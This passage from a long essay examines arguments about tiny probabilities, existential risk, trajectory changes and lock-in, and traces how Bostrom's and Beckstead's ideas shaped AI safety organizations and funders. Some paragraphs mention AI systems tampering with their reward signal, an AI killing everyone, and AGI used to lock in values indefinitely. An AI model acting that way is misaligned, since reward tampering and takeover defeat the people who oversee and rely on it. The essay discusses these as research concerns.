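Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every rule against chasing tiny probabilities has a serious drawback. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems a very good trade. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 99.9% × 99.9%, and with each further offer he multiplies the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999.

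After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. The person dies that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Any theory of such choices must be one of the following:

- **Reckless.** It recommends giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
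- **Timid.** At some point, it allows someone to refuse any increase in the reward, however large, to avoid a very slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitive.** It says that A is better than B and B is better than C, but not that A is better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough reward can always justify another slight fall in the probability of getting it. A finite number of such steps leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If the comparisons are consistent, the final gamble is better than the original certain reward, which makes the theory reckless.

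Total utilitarians who go by expected value are reckless, because each additional good life adds as much value as the last. They can avoid this by limiting how valuable any outcome can be, but the limit has strange consequences. If distant galaxies already contain enough happy people, the universe may be so close to the limit that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost no value. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this argument and a related one by Wilkinson.

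Ignoring every outcome below some probability also fails. Every possible future is extremely unlikely when described in enough detail, so the rule would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas improve the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties, but the result is still timid.

They also give an example that counts against timidity in general. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version would save 10,000 in 99 of every 100 successes and 999 in the other. Nearly everyone would prefer the improved version. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people, but in the remaining successes it saves nobody. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, even though every step was an improvement.

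Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories imply that even the tiniest chance of an infinite benefit is better than any certain finite one. So anyone who trusts Bostrom's largest estimates because expected value has no upper limit must also explain why religious promises of eternal happiness don't outweigh them. But this dilemma arises for everyone, including people who care only about malaria, so it does not show that we should ignore existential risk.

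### Does the case need tiny probabilities?

The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that a mugging requires very small probabilities as well as high stakes. An estimated 10% chance that humanity will die out this century is not very small. Yudkowsky has said that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large effects.

But even when a risk is large, a single donor may barely reduce it. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a $100 billion programme would make a substantial difference by reducing it to 9%. If every dollar contributes equally, a donor who gives $10,000 reduces the probability by one in a billion.

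Voting is similar, because millions of votes together decide an election even though any one of them very rarely does. Imagine a programme that would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point if 10 million donors paid for it. If each donor ignored effects smaller than one in a million, none of them would contribute. A *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen describes her argument that the far future can still matter greatly even if we discount small probabilities.

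The comparison with voting holds only if the programme as a whole has a reasonable chance of working. Voters know how their votes affect the result, but a donor to an untested safety project may not know whether it reduces the risk, does nothing or makes matters worse. If the whole programme has only a one in a quadrillion chance of helping, sharing the cost among many people doesn't make it a good bet.

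In the example, spending $100 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point saves an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, at $1,250 each. That is less than the best malaria charities spend to save a life, even without counting future generations. If the same $100 billion reduced the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, each life saved would cost $125,000. That would still be good value by American standards, but the programme would compete with malaria prevention only if future lives were counted.

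The case for priority needs far fewer future lives than Bostrom estimates. Someone could avoid recklessness by capping the value of the future at 1,000 times the value of everyone now alive, or 8 trillion lives. The table shows what various reductions in risk would then be worth, if survival were certain to lead to a future that good.

| Reduction in the risk of extinction | Average benefit with the cap |
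|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 80 billion lives |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800 million lives |
| Matheny's asteroid system (1 in 2 million) | 4 million lives |
| One millionth of one percentage point | 80,000 lives |
| One billionth of one billionth of one percentage point | less than one ten-millionth of a life |

Matheny's asteroid defence system still costs only $5,000 per life with the cap, so his case for it does not depend on an unlimited future. Bostrom's most extreme calculation depends on one because it multiplies 10⁵² lives by a probability of only 10⁻²², which is about the chance that the devil's last ticket works.

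## Is reducing existential risk the only way to improve the far future?

Even if a vast future matters more than anything else, avoiding catastrophe may not be the best way to improve it. Bostrom compared a small rise in the chance of survival with faster progress and with lives saved today, but not with other changes that might last as long as humanity does, such as better values or a fairer constitution. Beckstead raised this problem in a 2013 essay.

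### Trajectory changes

Beckstead distinguished three kinds of benefit. Proximate benefits are the fairly quick and predictable results of ordinary good deeds, such as curing a child's blindness or helping an old woman across the street. A good deed can also speed up development; saving a child's life, for instance, might make a country's economy grow very slightly faster. Finally, an action can cause a trajectory change, a lasting change in how well the future goes. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme example, and the loss of a species of dolphin that people love would be a much smaller one.

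If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mainly provided proximate benefits and sped up development. Beckstead contrasted this with the rise of Christianity, the writing of the US Constitution and the work of Karl Marx. These could easily have turned out differently, and their effects tend to persist. Social scientists call this path dependence, and their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survives largely because so many people have learned to use it. Beckstead was interested in effects that would last far longer.

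When a reader asked for examples of flaws that later people could not repair but that would fall short of an existential catastrophe, Beckstead tentatively suggested a few. People might divide up the world's resources when those who would use them best are too poor to get much. A constitution might favour some groups and require such a large majority to amend it that it is never reformed. A poor technical standard might cost too much to replace, though he expected this to waste only a tiny fraction of the future's value.

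Some later writers use the term more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes* excludes the prevention of existential catastrophe, which Beckstead had included. *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, a comment by MacAskill on a model of Ord's, separates "ensuring civilisational survival" from positive trajectory change. In the model, Ord calculates the value of the future as

*average value per year* × *number of years*

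A good future becomes 10% more valuable if it lasts 10% longer or if the average value of life in it rises by 10%. Raising the average is always an improvement, but a longer future is worse if life is bad on average.

### Beckstead's doubt about the fifth step

Beckstead reconstructed Bostrom's argument in six steps, which he repeated in a later essay for the Global Priorities Project:

1. Humanity's expected influence on the future is astronomically large.
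2. If so, the expected value of the future is also astronomically large.
3. If so, what matters most is to make the most of humanity's long-term potential.
4. Some actions can be expected to reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions affect existential risk.
6. Therefore, the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions affect existential risk.

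Beckstead doubted the fifth step because it assumes that no other kind of trajectory change is a better use of effort. The size of a problem is only a weak reason to work on it first, since people may be able to do far more about a smaller one. Extinction is a much bigger problem than a social norm that makes the future one millionth worse, but changing the norm could still be a better use of effort.

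For example, suppose one project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion, and another has a 1% chance of making the whole future one millionth better. If humanity will almost certainly survive anyway, the first project adds one billionth of the future's value. The second adds 0.01 × 0.000001, or ten billionths, so it is ten times as valuable even though the problem it addresses is a million times smaller.

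Beckstead therefore replaced existential risk with humanity's trajectory in the last three steps. He concluded that the best thing to do depends mainly on how actions change that trajectory. He considered this strictly more plausible than the original, though less focused, and he was right on both counts. Preventing a catastrophe is one way to change the trajectory, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion can also accept Beckstead's. But anyone who accepts Beckstead's still has to work out which actions change the trajectory most.

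The wider conclusion can also appeal to people who see no value in creating extra lives. In the later essay, Beckstead used Parfit's example of a community that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The choice also changes who is born, so none of the later people are worse off than they would have been. Most people still think the community should conserve its resources.

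Beckstead added that if conservation would improve life for 100 times as many future people, it seems 100 times as important. On this principle, improving the lives of a vast number of future people could matter more than any short-term benefit, even if preventing extinction does not. Some philosophers reject the principle because they think each improvement matters less when many people already exist.

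### Why Beckstead favoured broad measures

Deflecting an asteroid is a targeted measure, because it deals with one danger. Economic growth, help for the poor and education for talented young people are broad measures, which might improve the future in many ways that nobody can list in advance. Persuading powerful people to care about the far future falls somewhere in between.

Beckstead thought his conclusion favoured broad measures, though he did not consider the question settled. Researchers can try to list the largest existential risks and find ways to reduce each of them. Smaller trajectory changes are too numerous to address one by one, and people often cannot recognize them at the time. Nobody could have predicted the lasting influence of Jesus's life, for instance. Beckstead thought that the worse people are at predicting something, the less their plans should depend on specific predictions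 about it. The broad measures he suggested included improving education, parenting, science and political systems, and spreading humanitarian values.

The effects of broad measures are also hard to predict. One reader asked what foreseeable influence the 12th-century theologian Peter Abelard had on modern values. The reader also asked for figures comparing broad measures with existential risk reduction, and Beckstead had none. He replied that some conditions today might still be systematically more likely than others to lead to good outcomes. This seems plausible for good education or competent government. But if nobody can foresee the lasting effects of a particular measure, some of those effects may well be harmful.

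Beckstead compared targeted attempts to shape the far future, which prepare for specific turning points, with broad attempts, which increase humanity's ability to handle whatever comes. He acknowledged that both involve guesswork, since targeted plans often have many speculative steps and broad ones rely on assumptions about how ordinary improvements affect the distant future. He took up the comparison again in a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*.

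Bostrom pointed out that maxipok, his rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, does not require direct methods. Someone who follows it should choose education over asteroid defence if education reduces existential risk more. Broad measures can therefore be right even if Beckstead's objection to the fifth step is wrong.

### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom warned that one can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, but that a philosopher who weakened it to "do what is best" would have achieved "perfect sterility." He also noted that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, because the term includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state. Of Beckstead's examples, an unfair constitution might qualify if it wasted most of humanity's potential, but a poor technical standard would not.

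Bostrom thought that the more sharply the likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones, the more useful the concept of existential risk is. If many intermediate futures are about equally likely, a more complicated calculation is needed. He observed that extinction fits the sharp division well, and mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilizations would gradually approach the best possible course. But he accepted that values and international coordination might vary by degrees, and the value of the future with them.

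Yudkowsky argued that the dangers themselves justified the sharp division. He cited Parfit's point about killing the last survivors, and expected the creation of self-improving artificial intelligence to be a test that humanity either passes or fails. Beckstead agreed that such thresholds may exist, but thought that power might remain spread among many people and institutions, in which case smaller differences could matter a great deal.

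Beckstead and Bostrom therefore agreed that the main question was how much the futures of surviving civilizations are likely to differ. Beckstead concluded that, without high confidence that these futures will be close to the best possible, Bostrom's argument alone cannot show that reducing existential risk should take priority.

### Splitting an action's impact in two

In January 2026, MacAskill and Guive Assadi developed this objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare each action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. They use two quantities:

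- *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It is *P*ₓ if someone takes the action and *P*_b in the baseline.
- *K* is the expected value of the future if there is no existential catastrophe. It is *K*ₓ with the action and *K*_b in the baseline.

If a future after an existential catastrophe is worth nothing, the action's overall impact is *P*ₓ*K*ₓ − *P*_b*K*_b. This equals

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

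The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also be more authoritarian and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If a future without the world government is worth 1, the figures are:

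| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding catastrophe | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if there is no catastrophe | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01. The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The world government therefore causes a net loss of 0.04, but someone following maxipok would choose it because it makes catastrophe less likely.

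The example shows that safety and a good future can conflict, but the result depends on the numbers MacAskill and Assadi chose. If the risk without a world government were above 5%, creating one would be the better choice. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, the government's harm would also have to last more than 200 million years to outweigh the gain in safety. If the government fell after 1,000 years, the gain would be 200,000 times as large as the loss.

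### Three defences of dichotomy

Maxipok depends on the assumption that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best, whatever people do. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy, and they consider three reasons to believe it and reject them all.

**Good societies might converge** on the best course, an idea that comes from Bostrom. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. A civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might eventually achieve 90%. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

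Wealth might make convergence more likely. People usually benefit less from each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but they may care just as much about the millionth dollar they spend on a moral cause as about the first. If people preferred to spend on moral causes once they had spent $1 million on themselves, someone with $1 billion would devote 99.9% of it to moral causes.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no such limit. People might want to live as long as possible or to keep collecting star systems. Moral spending can also be misguided, as when people build endless temples to a favoured god. A reader answered that people who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should move towards agreement as they share evidence. This is a good point about people who are open to changing their minds but, as the reader acknowledged, it does not apply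 when one person cares specifically about cows and another specifically about chickens.

**The best futures might be easy to reach.** Few people would give up a future where 100 billion happy, free people live in peace on a restored Earth for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If value has an upper limit that such a society nearly reaches, most futures without a catastrophe might be close to the best.

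The limit on how good things can get has to be low enough for most civilizations to come close to it, but high enough that the world has not already reached it. There is no obvious limit to how bad things can get, since ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi note that humanity could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a good society around one star is near the upper limit, filling all those systems with suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. If the chance of that were even slightly above 1 in 10²², survival would be bad on average, and maxipok would be the wrong rule.

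One reader thought such a future very unlikely because people could end their lives if living became unbearable. The reader made an exception for beings that someone creates and torments to threaten others. This argument also fails for animals, prisoners and any artificial minds that cannot end their lives.

**The best uses of resources might be far better than the rest.** If one use of energy and matter produces over 1,000 times as much value as almost any other likely use, a civilization that doesn't adopt it will probably achieve almost none of the value it could have. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium." If pleasure is all that matters, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy.

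The evidence comes from human experience and is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too.

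MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble. The gamble offers a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would probably choose the guarantee, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is 1,000 times better than their own best moments. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience, and human beings did not evolve to be as happy as possible. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided about whether the best uses are this much better.

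### Two arguments against dichotomy

Groups with different values might divide up the future's resources. If the groups that make the best use of resources control 30% of space, and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible. The future's value depends on that share, so it could fall anywhere between almost worthless and the best possible, even if the best uses are vastly better than the rest.

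If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, raising that share from 30% to 31% would be worth as much as raising the chance by 2.7 percentage points. This comparison doesn't show which would be easier to achieve.

A reader objected that if there are very many groups, their differences will average out. For example, if 10,000 groups of equal size each have an independent 30% chance of using their resources well, there is about a 97% chance that between 29% and 31% of all resources will go to good use. Preventing extinction before the groups separate could then matter most. The objection works if people can influence only a few of the groups, but not if they can change the values that all the groups start with, because that would let them change each group's 30% chance.

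MacAskill and Assadi also argue that nobody should be sure of dichotomy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every surviving civilization achieves the best future, and a 50% chance that surviving civilizations are spread evenly between worthless and the best. A surviving civilization then has a 40% chance of achieving between 10% and 90% of the possible value, so an uncertain person should not expect only extremes.

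MacAskill and Assadi concede that this argument is too simple. If the best futures would be far more valuable under dichotomy, the possibility that dichotomy is true could dominate the calculation. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to a theory on which the best uses of resources are 100,000 times better than the rest, and more still to one on which they are ten billion times better. They see this as another case of the problem of tiny probabilities and enormous values, and as a reason to distrust the reasoning.

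### Can values and institutions last forever?

Maxipok might also be right if nothing except existential catastrophe has permanent effects. The effects of dictatorships, wars and changes in values might fade over millions of years. One of Beckstead's readers thought changes to today's religions and political systems would matter as little in 5,000 years as changes in ancient Egypt matter now.

MacAskill and Assadi observe that this would support a different rule, to maximize the chance that civilization survives. If artificial intelligence killed everyone and built a lasting but worthless civilization of its own, that would be an existential catastrophe even though civilization had survived.

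They also think permanent effects are likely. By "lock-in" they mean that civilization enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They consider this at least as likely this century as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI).** This is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task people can. A government could use it to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Digital agents can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and compare themselves with earlier versions to check that their goals have not changed.
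- **Space settlement.** Attackers would have to cross enormous distances, while defenders could create clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If defence is this much easier than attack, the first groups to claim star systems might keep them forever.

Temporary power can also become permanent. A dictator who is secure for ten years could use that time to find a way to rule for 20 more, and AGI might arrive before those 20 years end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that people might use neuroscience or brain-computer interfaces to alter their own minds. Religious believers, for example, could make their faith much harder to lose.

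Both mechanisms are plausible, but neither comes with a probability estimate, and the comparison with extinction is a matter of judgment. One reader doubted that even an AGI would keep its values forever. It would continue learning about the world, and new evidence might change how it understands the concepts in its original goals. If its decisions were partly random, it might also escape lock-in by chance. Backups help protect against accidental changes, but they don't show how to apply an old constitution to a situation its writers never imagined.

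MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges," events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Some of their proposals would delay lock-in, such as a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or treaties that expire unless countries renew them. Others would improve what gets locked in, for example by preventing any one country or company from controlling AGI, or by encouraging moral debate before people make irreversible decisions.

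### Are most lock-ins existential catastrophes?

In his forum comments, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt proposed a weaker form of dichotomy. He suspects that most lock-ins that predictably take humanity away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If so, they would themselves be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already fall under maxipok. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not.

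Ord replied similarly when MacAskill suggested that a society with mistaken values might never choose to correct them. If the society locked in the wrong moral system forever, Ord might count that as an existential catastrophe. He thought a better counterexample would involve a smaller loss or only partial lock-in.

This is a good defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb, but it depends on how much value a typical lock-in destroys. If the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than the rest, almost any lasting moral mistake is a catastrophe. But a civilization that misses the best uses still achieves half of what it could if they are only twice as good, and maxipok gives no weight to the other half. Cotton-Barratt therefore needs one of the reasons for dichotomy to be at least roughly right, although he can allow more exceptions than the strict version does.

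He also objected that MacAskill and Assadi show only that some actions may be better than those maxipok recommends. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance on finding such actions and an argument that people who look for them would do better on average. The same difficulty came up in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, a forum discussion in March 2025 about whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which humanity survives. Participants kept asking what anyone could do to make those futures better.

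A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that people do not know how to reduce existential risk either. They disagree, for example, about whether to slow AI down or to press ahead, hoping to make it safe before someone less careful builds it. The criticism of maxipok is fair, but it applies at least as much to the alternative, since it is also hard to know whether slowing AI down would lead to better values.

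Another reader thought countries could cooperate more easily on survival than on values. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. This objection applies more to attempts to choose what gets locked in than to attempts to delay lock-in. For example, rival countries could agree not to claim other star systems for 50 years without agreeing on who should eventually have them.

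## How did these arguments shape AI safety priorities?

Several organizations that work on or fund AI safety have explained in writing why they chose it, and some cite Bostrom or Beckstead. These statements are better evidence of influence than similar ideas alone, because many people who fear AI have never heard of the astronomical waste argument.

To get from Bostrom's argument to prioritizing AI safety, one must accept both that reducing existential risk should come before other causes and that AI deserves more of that effort than pandemics, nuclear war or asteroids. The texts from 2003 to 2013 contain long arguments for the first claim but much less about the second.

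### Organizations that cited Bostrom and Beckstead

These arguments most clearly shaped the priorities of the Singularity Institute, an American research organization renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, set out the reasoning in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). "Friendly AI" was MIRI's name for smarter-than-human AI that has a positive impact. Muehlhauser began with Beckstead's thesis that humanity's long-run path matters most, then argued that superintelligence is probably inevitable and will affect that path more than anything else.

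Beckstead suggested a more formal version of the argument, without necessarily endorsing it:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this.
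5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Only the first premise comes from the general case about the far future. Muehlhauser credited much of the support for the second to *Superintelligence*, a book that Bostrom was still writing. He explained that premise by comparing humanity to people launching a probe to settle distant solar systems that will soon be out of reach. Their actions on Earth can affect those systems only by changing what the probe carries. Muehlhauser thought the fourth premise was the most dubious and least explored.

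In a short profile, MIRI (2014) gave the same two reasons, the number of future people and the power of AI to shape their lives, and cited Beckstead for one and Bostrom for the other. These documents show how MIRI justified its work in 2013 and 2014, but they can't explain why MIRI exists, because it was founded in 2000, three years before *Astronomical Waste* was published.

In a 2013 essay, Beckstead wrote that a number of people in the effective altruism movement cited Bostrom's argument as their main justification for prioritizing existential risk reduction. In the discussion that followed, he added that some people's interest in Friendly AI seemed to depend heavily on that argument. He thought the case for Friendly AI depended more on practical details, such as how much researchers could achieve and how many were already working on the problem.

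80,000 Hours, a British organization that gives career advice to people who want to do good, ranked safeguarding the future as the world's biggest priority. Its *The case for reducing existential risks* says the comparison with other problems draws heavily on Bostrom's 2013 paper and on unpublished work by Ord. It also argues from the interests of people now alive. If there is a 3% chance of extinction in the next century and the population reaches 10 billion, the expected number of deaths is 300 million, which 80,000 Hours thinks is probably more than the diseases of poverty will cause.

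Bostrom's persuasiveness helped bring about the Future of Humanity Institute. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, he talked about existential risk with James Martin, a wealthy writer on technology, who was reportedly "blown away." In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and the university used a small part of it to found the institute. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at the institute, which closed in 2024.

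The 2013 article by Beckstead, Singer and Wage brought the general argument to a wider audience. They asked readers to imagine that the Toba eruption had killed all our ancestors. The deaths and suffering at the time would seem trivial beside the loss of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived since. However, the article does not mention AI, so a reader could accept its whole argument and choose to work on pandemics. It lists asteroids, engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as risks, and suggests better bunkers and disease surveillance.

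### How AI came to rank first

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of how likely he thought they were. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. The table compares his ranking with the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from the 2008 conference poll, and with Ord's 2020 estimates of existential catastrophe within 100 years, as reproduced by 80,000 Hours.

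| Danger | Bostrom, 2002 | Conference poll, 2008 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 4th | 5% | 10% |
| Weapons based on nanotechnology | 1st | 5% | not listed separately |
| Engineered disease | 5th | 2% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1% | 0.1% |

Ord estimates the total existential risk at 1 in 6, and AI accounts for about three fifths of it. AI ranks first because of these estimates, not because of any view about future generations. If both risks were equally easy to reduce, someone who cared about the future as much as Ord but put the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 would have more reason to work on engineered diseases.

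The detailed case about AI came mostly from other texts. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made an early version of it in a 2008 collection on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He argued that a powerful system with badly chosen goals could be impossible to correct, and later added that a well-designed one could protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom developed the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an early report for donors, recommended the book as the most detailed argument for one kind of AI risk, but did not endorse everything in it.

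The same small group supplied much of both arguments, but neither depends on the other. A person can believe that superintelligence might kill everyone without thinking that the loss of future lives matters, or hold the total view and think superintelligence is impossible.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose AI

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the best-documented case of a funder changing its mind. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier started the charity evaluator GiveWell, was at first a critic. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he wrote that the institute's argument about AI had always seemed to him to skip important steps and make major unjustified assumptions. Muehlhauser answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, defending both existential risk reduction and his institute as ways to do the most good.

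Karnofsky did not adopt Bostrom's framework. In *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he said it was right to be interested in global catastrophic risks, not existential ones. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future* (2014), he broadly accepted that most of the good his organization did might reach future generations. Without this belief, he would probably have favoured aid to poor countries and taken far more interest in animal welfare. But he gave "only limited weight" to the astronomical waste argument, because it relies on speculative predictions about the distant future.

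He also disagreed that valuing the far future means one should concentrate on preventing catastrophes. He argued that inventions such as the steam engine enormously improved later people's lives, though their makers were mostly pursuing practical aims. Even someone who accepted everything in *Astronomical Waste* might therefore do the most good by finding reliable ways to help people now.

Two years later, Karnofsky made AI a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he estimated at least a 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He had long considered the problem important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so early. He changed his mind because he came to take the 20-year possibility seriously and because researchers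 convinced him that there were already technical problems to study, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it for good behaviour.

In the main text of his 2016 essay, Karnofsky appeals to expected value and very high stakes, but not to astronomical waste. He already cared about future generations in 2014, so that concern cannot explain what changed by 2016. It may still have been necessary for his focus on AI, since he said he would otherwise have looked more to poverty and animals. He also wrote that AI would have been important enough for a focus area even with a negligible chance of transformative AI within 20 years, though he would have given it a lower priority. The shorter timescale therefore explains how much he committed to AI better than why he was interested in it.

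The arguments also gained influence through personal connections. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and been a research associate at MIRI. One of Karnofsky's reservations was that his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community might be an "echo chamber" reinforcing his views. According to MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), Muehlhauser left MIRI for Open Philanthropy in June 2015, at first to investigate subjects such as nutrition science. He later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance.

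Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy in 2014. He later ran the FTX Future Fund, which the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. He and his colleagues resigned when FTX collapsed that November. He then co-founded the Secure AI Project, which promotes AI safety laws in the United States.

Matheny directed IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for American intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. He then worked on technology and national security in the White House before becoming president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments, in 2022. Two people who made the original argument, Matheny among them, thus gained influence over large budgets and AI policy.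 His jobs covered far more than extinction, though, so they don't show that he decided policy by counting future lives.

### Did progress in AI matter more?

An alternative explanation is that AI improved quickly and began to look dangerous within people's own lifetimes. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years before it made AI the focus of its new work. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons for the change: companies might plausibly develop artificial general intelligence within a decade, the risks were significant, and people had done little to reduce them. 80,000 Hours had long been concerned about future generations, but its forecast had become more urgent.

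Some people inside the movement came to think that longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, was unnecessary. Zabel (2023) made this case in *EA and Longtermism* after leading an Open Philanthropy team that recruited people to longtermism. She guessed that if she and her colleagues lost their memories and then heard that existential dangers might be imminent, they would probably not reinvent longtermism as the best way to interest other people. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* that it is better to discuss whether we are all likely to die soon than how our actions will affect the year 30,000. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* adds that most high-priority work can be justified without longtermism.

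Progress in AI does not explain the earliest work well. In 2014 MIRI expected smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century "if not sooner," and thought that perhaps fewer than five people in the world worked full-time on making it friendly. A donor who cared only about people then alive could have chosen among many problems that were more pressing. The arguments about future generations probably did most to recruit the small group who started early, and their interest grew into a large field mainly because progress in AI sped up.

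### Future generations or people now alive?

Recent public warnings mostly don't mention the distant future. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording resembles the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, but that doesn't show that the signers accepted his argument. In October 2025 a statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it. Among the risks, it listed lost jobs, lost freedoms and threats to national security as well as extinction.

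Estimates of near-term danger can make the appeal to later generations unnecessary. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter, *AISN #81*, that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) A 10% chance of losing 8 billion people equals 800 million expected deaths. Anyone who accepts that estimate and believes safety research can reduce the risk has a strong reason to support the research, even without counting future generations.

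Funders changed their language too. Open Philanthropy once had a "longtermist" team alongside one for global health and wellbeing. A group with "Longtermism" in its name later became its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building team. In *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program*, the foundation said it had renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI." It still called extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible," and justified its work on catastrophes mainly on the grounds that markets and governments provide too little safety. Bostrom had used the same public-good argument, which does not depend on the interests of future generations.

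This new language may not reflect what people privately believe. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, noticed that organizations were talking about global catastrophic risks instead of longtermism, and guessed that they did so almost entirely out of concern for public relations. He thought it somewhat deceptive to recruit people with one reason while acting on another. He also pointed out that the new label blurs Parfit's distinction between the death of 99% of people and the death of everyone.

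Several readers disagreed with him in the discussion of *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*. One worked on technical AI safety and was not a longtermist. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities, said it had changed its label to include donors who worry about the next few decades as well as those who want to protect future generations. Their replies show that at least part of the change reflects real differences in motive.

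### From extinction to concentrated power

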